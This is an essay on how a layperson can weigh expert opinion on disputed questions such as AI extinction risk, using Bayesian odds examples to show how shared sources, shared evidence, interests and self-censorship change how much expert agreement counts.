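A claim can be true whatever its origin, but most people cannot check claims about AI risk or heritability themselves and have to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: the arguments they make against each other, the number of other experts on each side, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. A field's associations are evidence about interests and biases. They also affect how much weight to give the number of experts on each side. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

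Suppose that a layperson gives some claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ten experts then endorse it. Each of them gets questions of this kind right 60 per cent of the time, so each is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the ten reached their views independently, the layperson should multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times:

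(1 / 9) × 1.5¹⁰ = 6.4, or a probability of about 86 per cent

If nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, the layperson has only one opinion to go on:

(1 / 9) × 1.5 = 0.17, or a probability of about 14 per cent

The shared source removes most of the evidential weight of the experts' agreement, but it does not lower the probability below the original 10 per cent. Learning that ten people belong to the same movement may be a reason to count them as one witness, but it is no reason to believe the opposite of what they say.

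Real experts are seldom pure followers. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's rule about non-independent opinions does not hold in general. To see why, suppose the nine followers in the example always accept a correct claim from their source, but each independently has a 20 per cent chance of noticing an error and refusing to go along. Each one who agrees then multiplies the odds that the claim is correct by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and the probability rises to about 55 per cent. Even modest checking makes agreement considerably stronger evidence, so independent replication would improve AI safety's credibility more than another open letter would.

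Experts who think independently may still rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, question the classic result that a large enough group of independent, competent jurors is almost certain to be right. If the evidence is misleading, adding jurors does not help. In the example, suppose that all the available evidence points the right way 90 per cent of the time. It can then multiply the odds by at most 9, which raises the probability from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, however many experts study it.

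A layperson should not count a close-knit community's estimates of the risk of human extinction as hundreds of separate opinions. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the subject by another route, so their views add more than another estimate from within that community would. But nobody has seen an AI cause an extinction, so all of them are reasoning from much the same limited evidence.

Interests can be treated the same way. A warning provides no information if the expert would have given it whether or not it was true. A warning that costs the speaker money, as Coxon's did, is more informative, and so is a company evaluator's statement that the company's evidence is inadequate.

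Silence can also distort the count. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, a survey about ten disputed conclusions, professors who were more conservative reported more self-censorship on all ten. The review *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in which 9 to 25 per cent of academics, and 43 per cent of doctoral students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. When psychologists seem to agree on such a subject, outsiders therefore cannot tell how many dissenters are keeping quiet. OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreements created the same difficulty.

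The easier a claim is to check, the less reason there is to discount it because of who made it. A critic who distrusts effective altruists can reasonably give less weight to their estimates of extinction risk, but if they publish a test of whether a model lies, with the code, the critic should run it or find someone who has. Critics' opinions should also be weighed by their source. When dozens of accounts repeated the White House's line on effective altruism in September 2026, a careful reader could reasonably count them as roughly one opinion.
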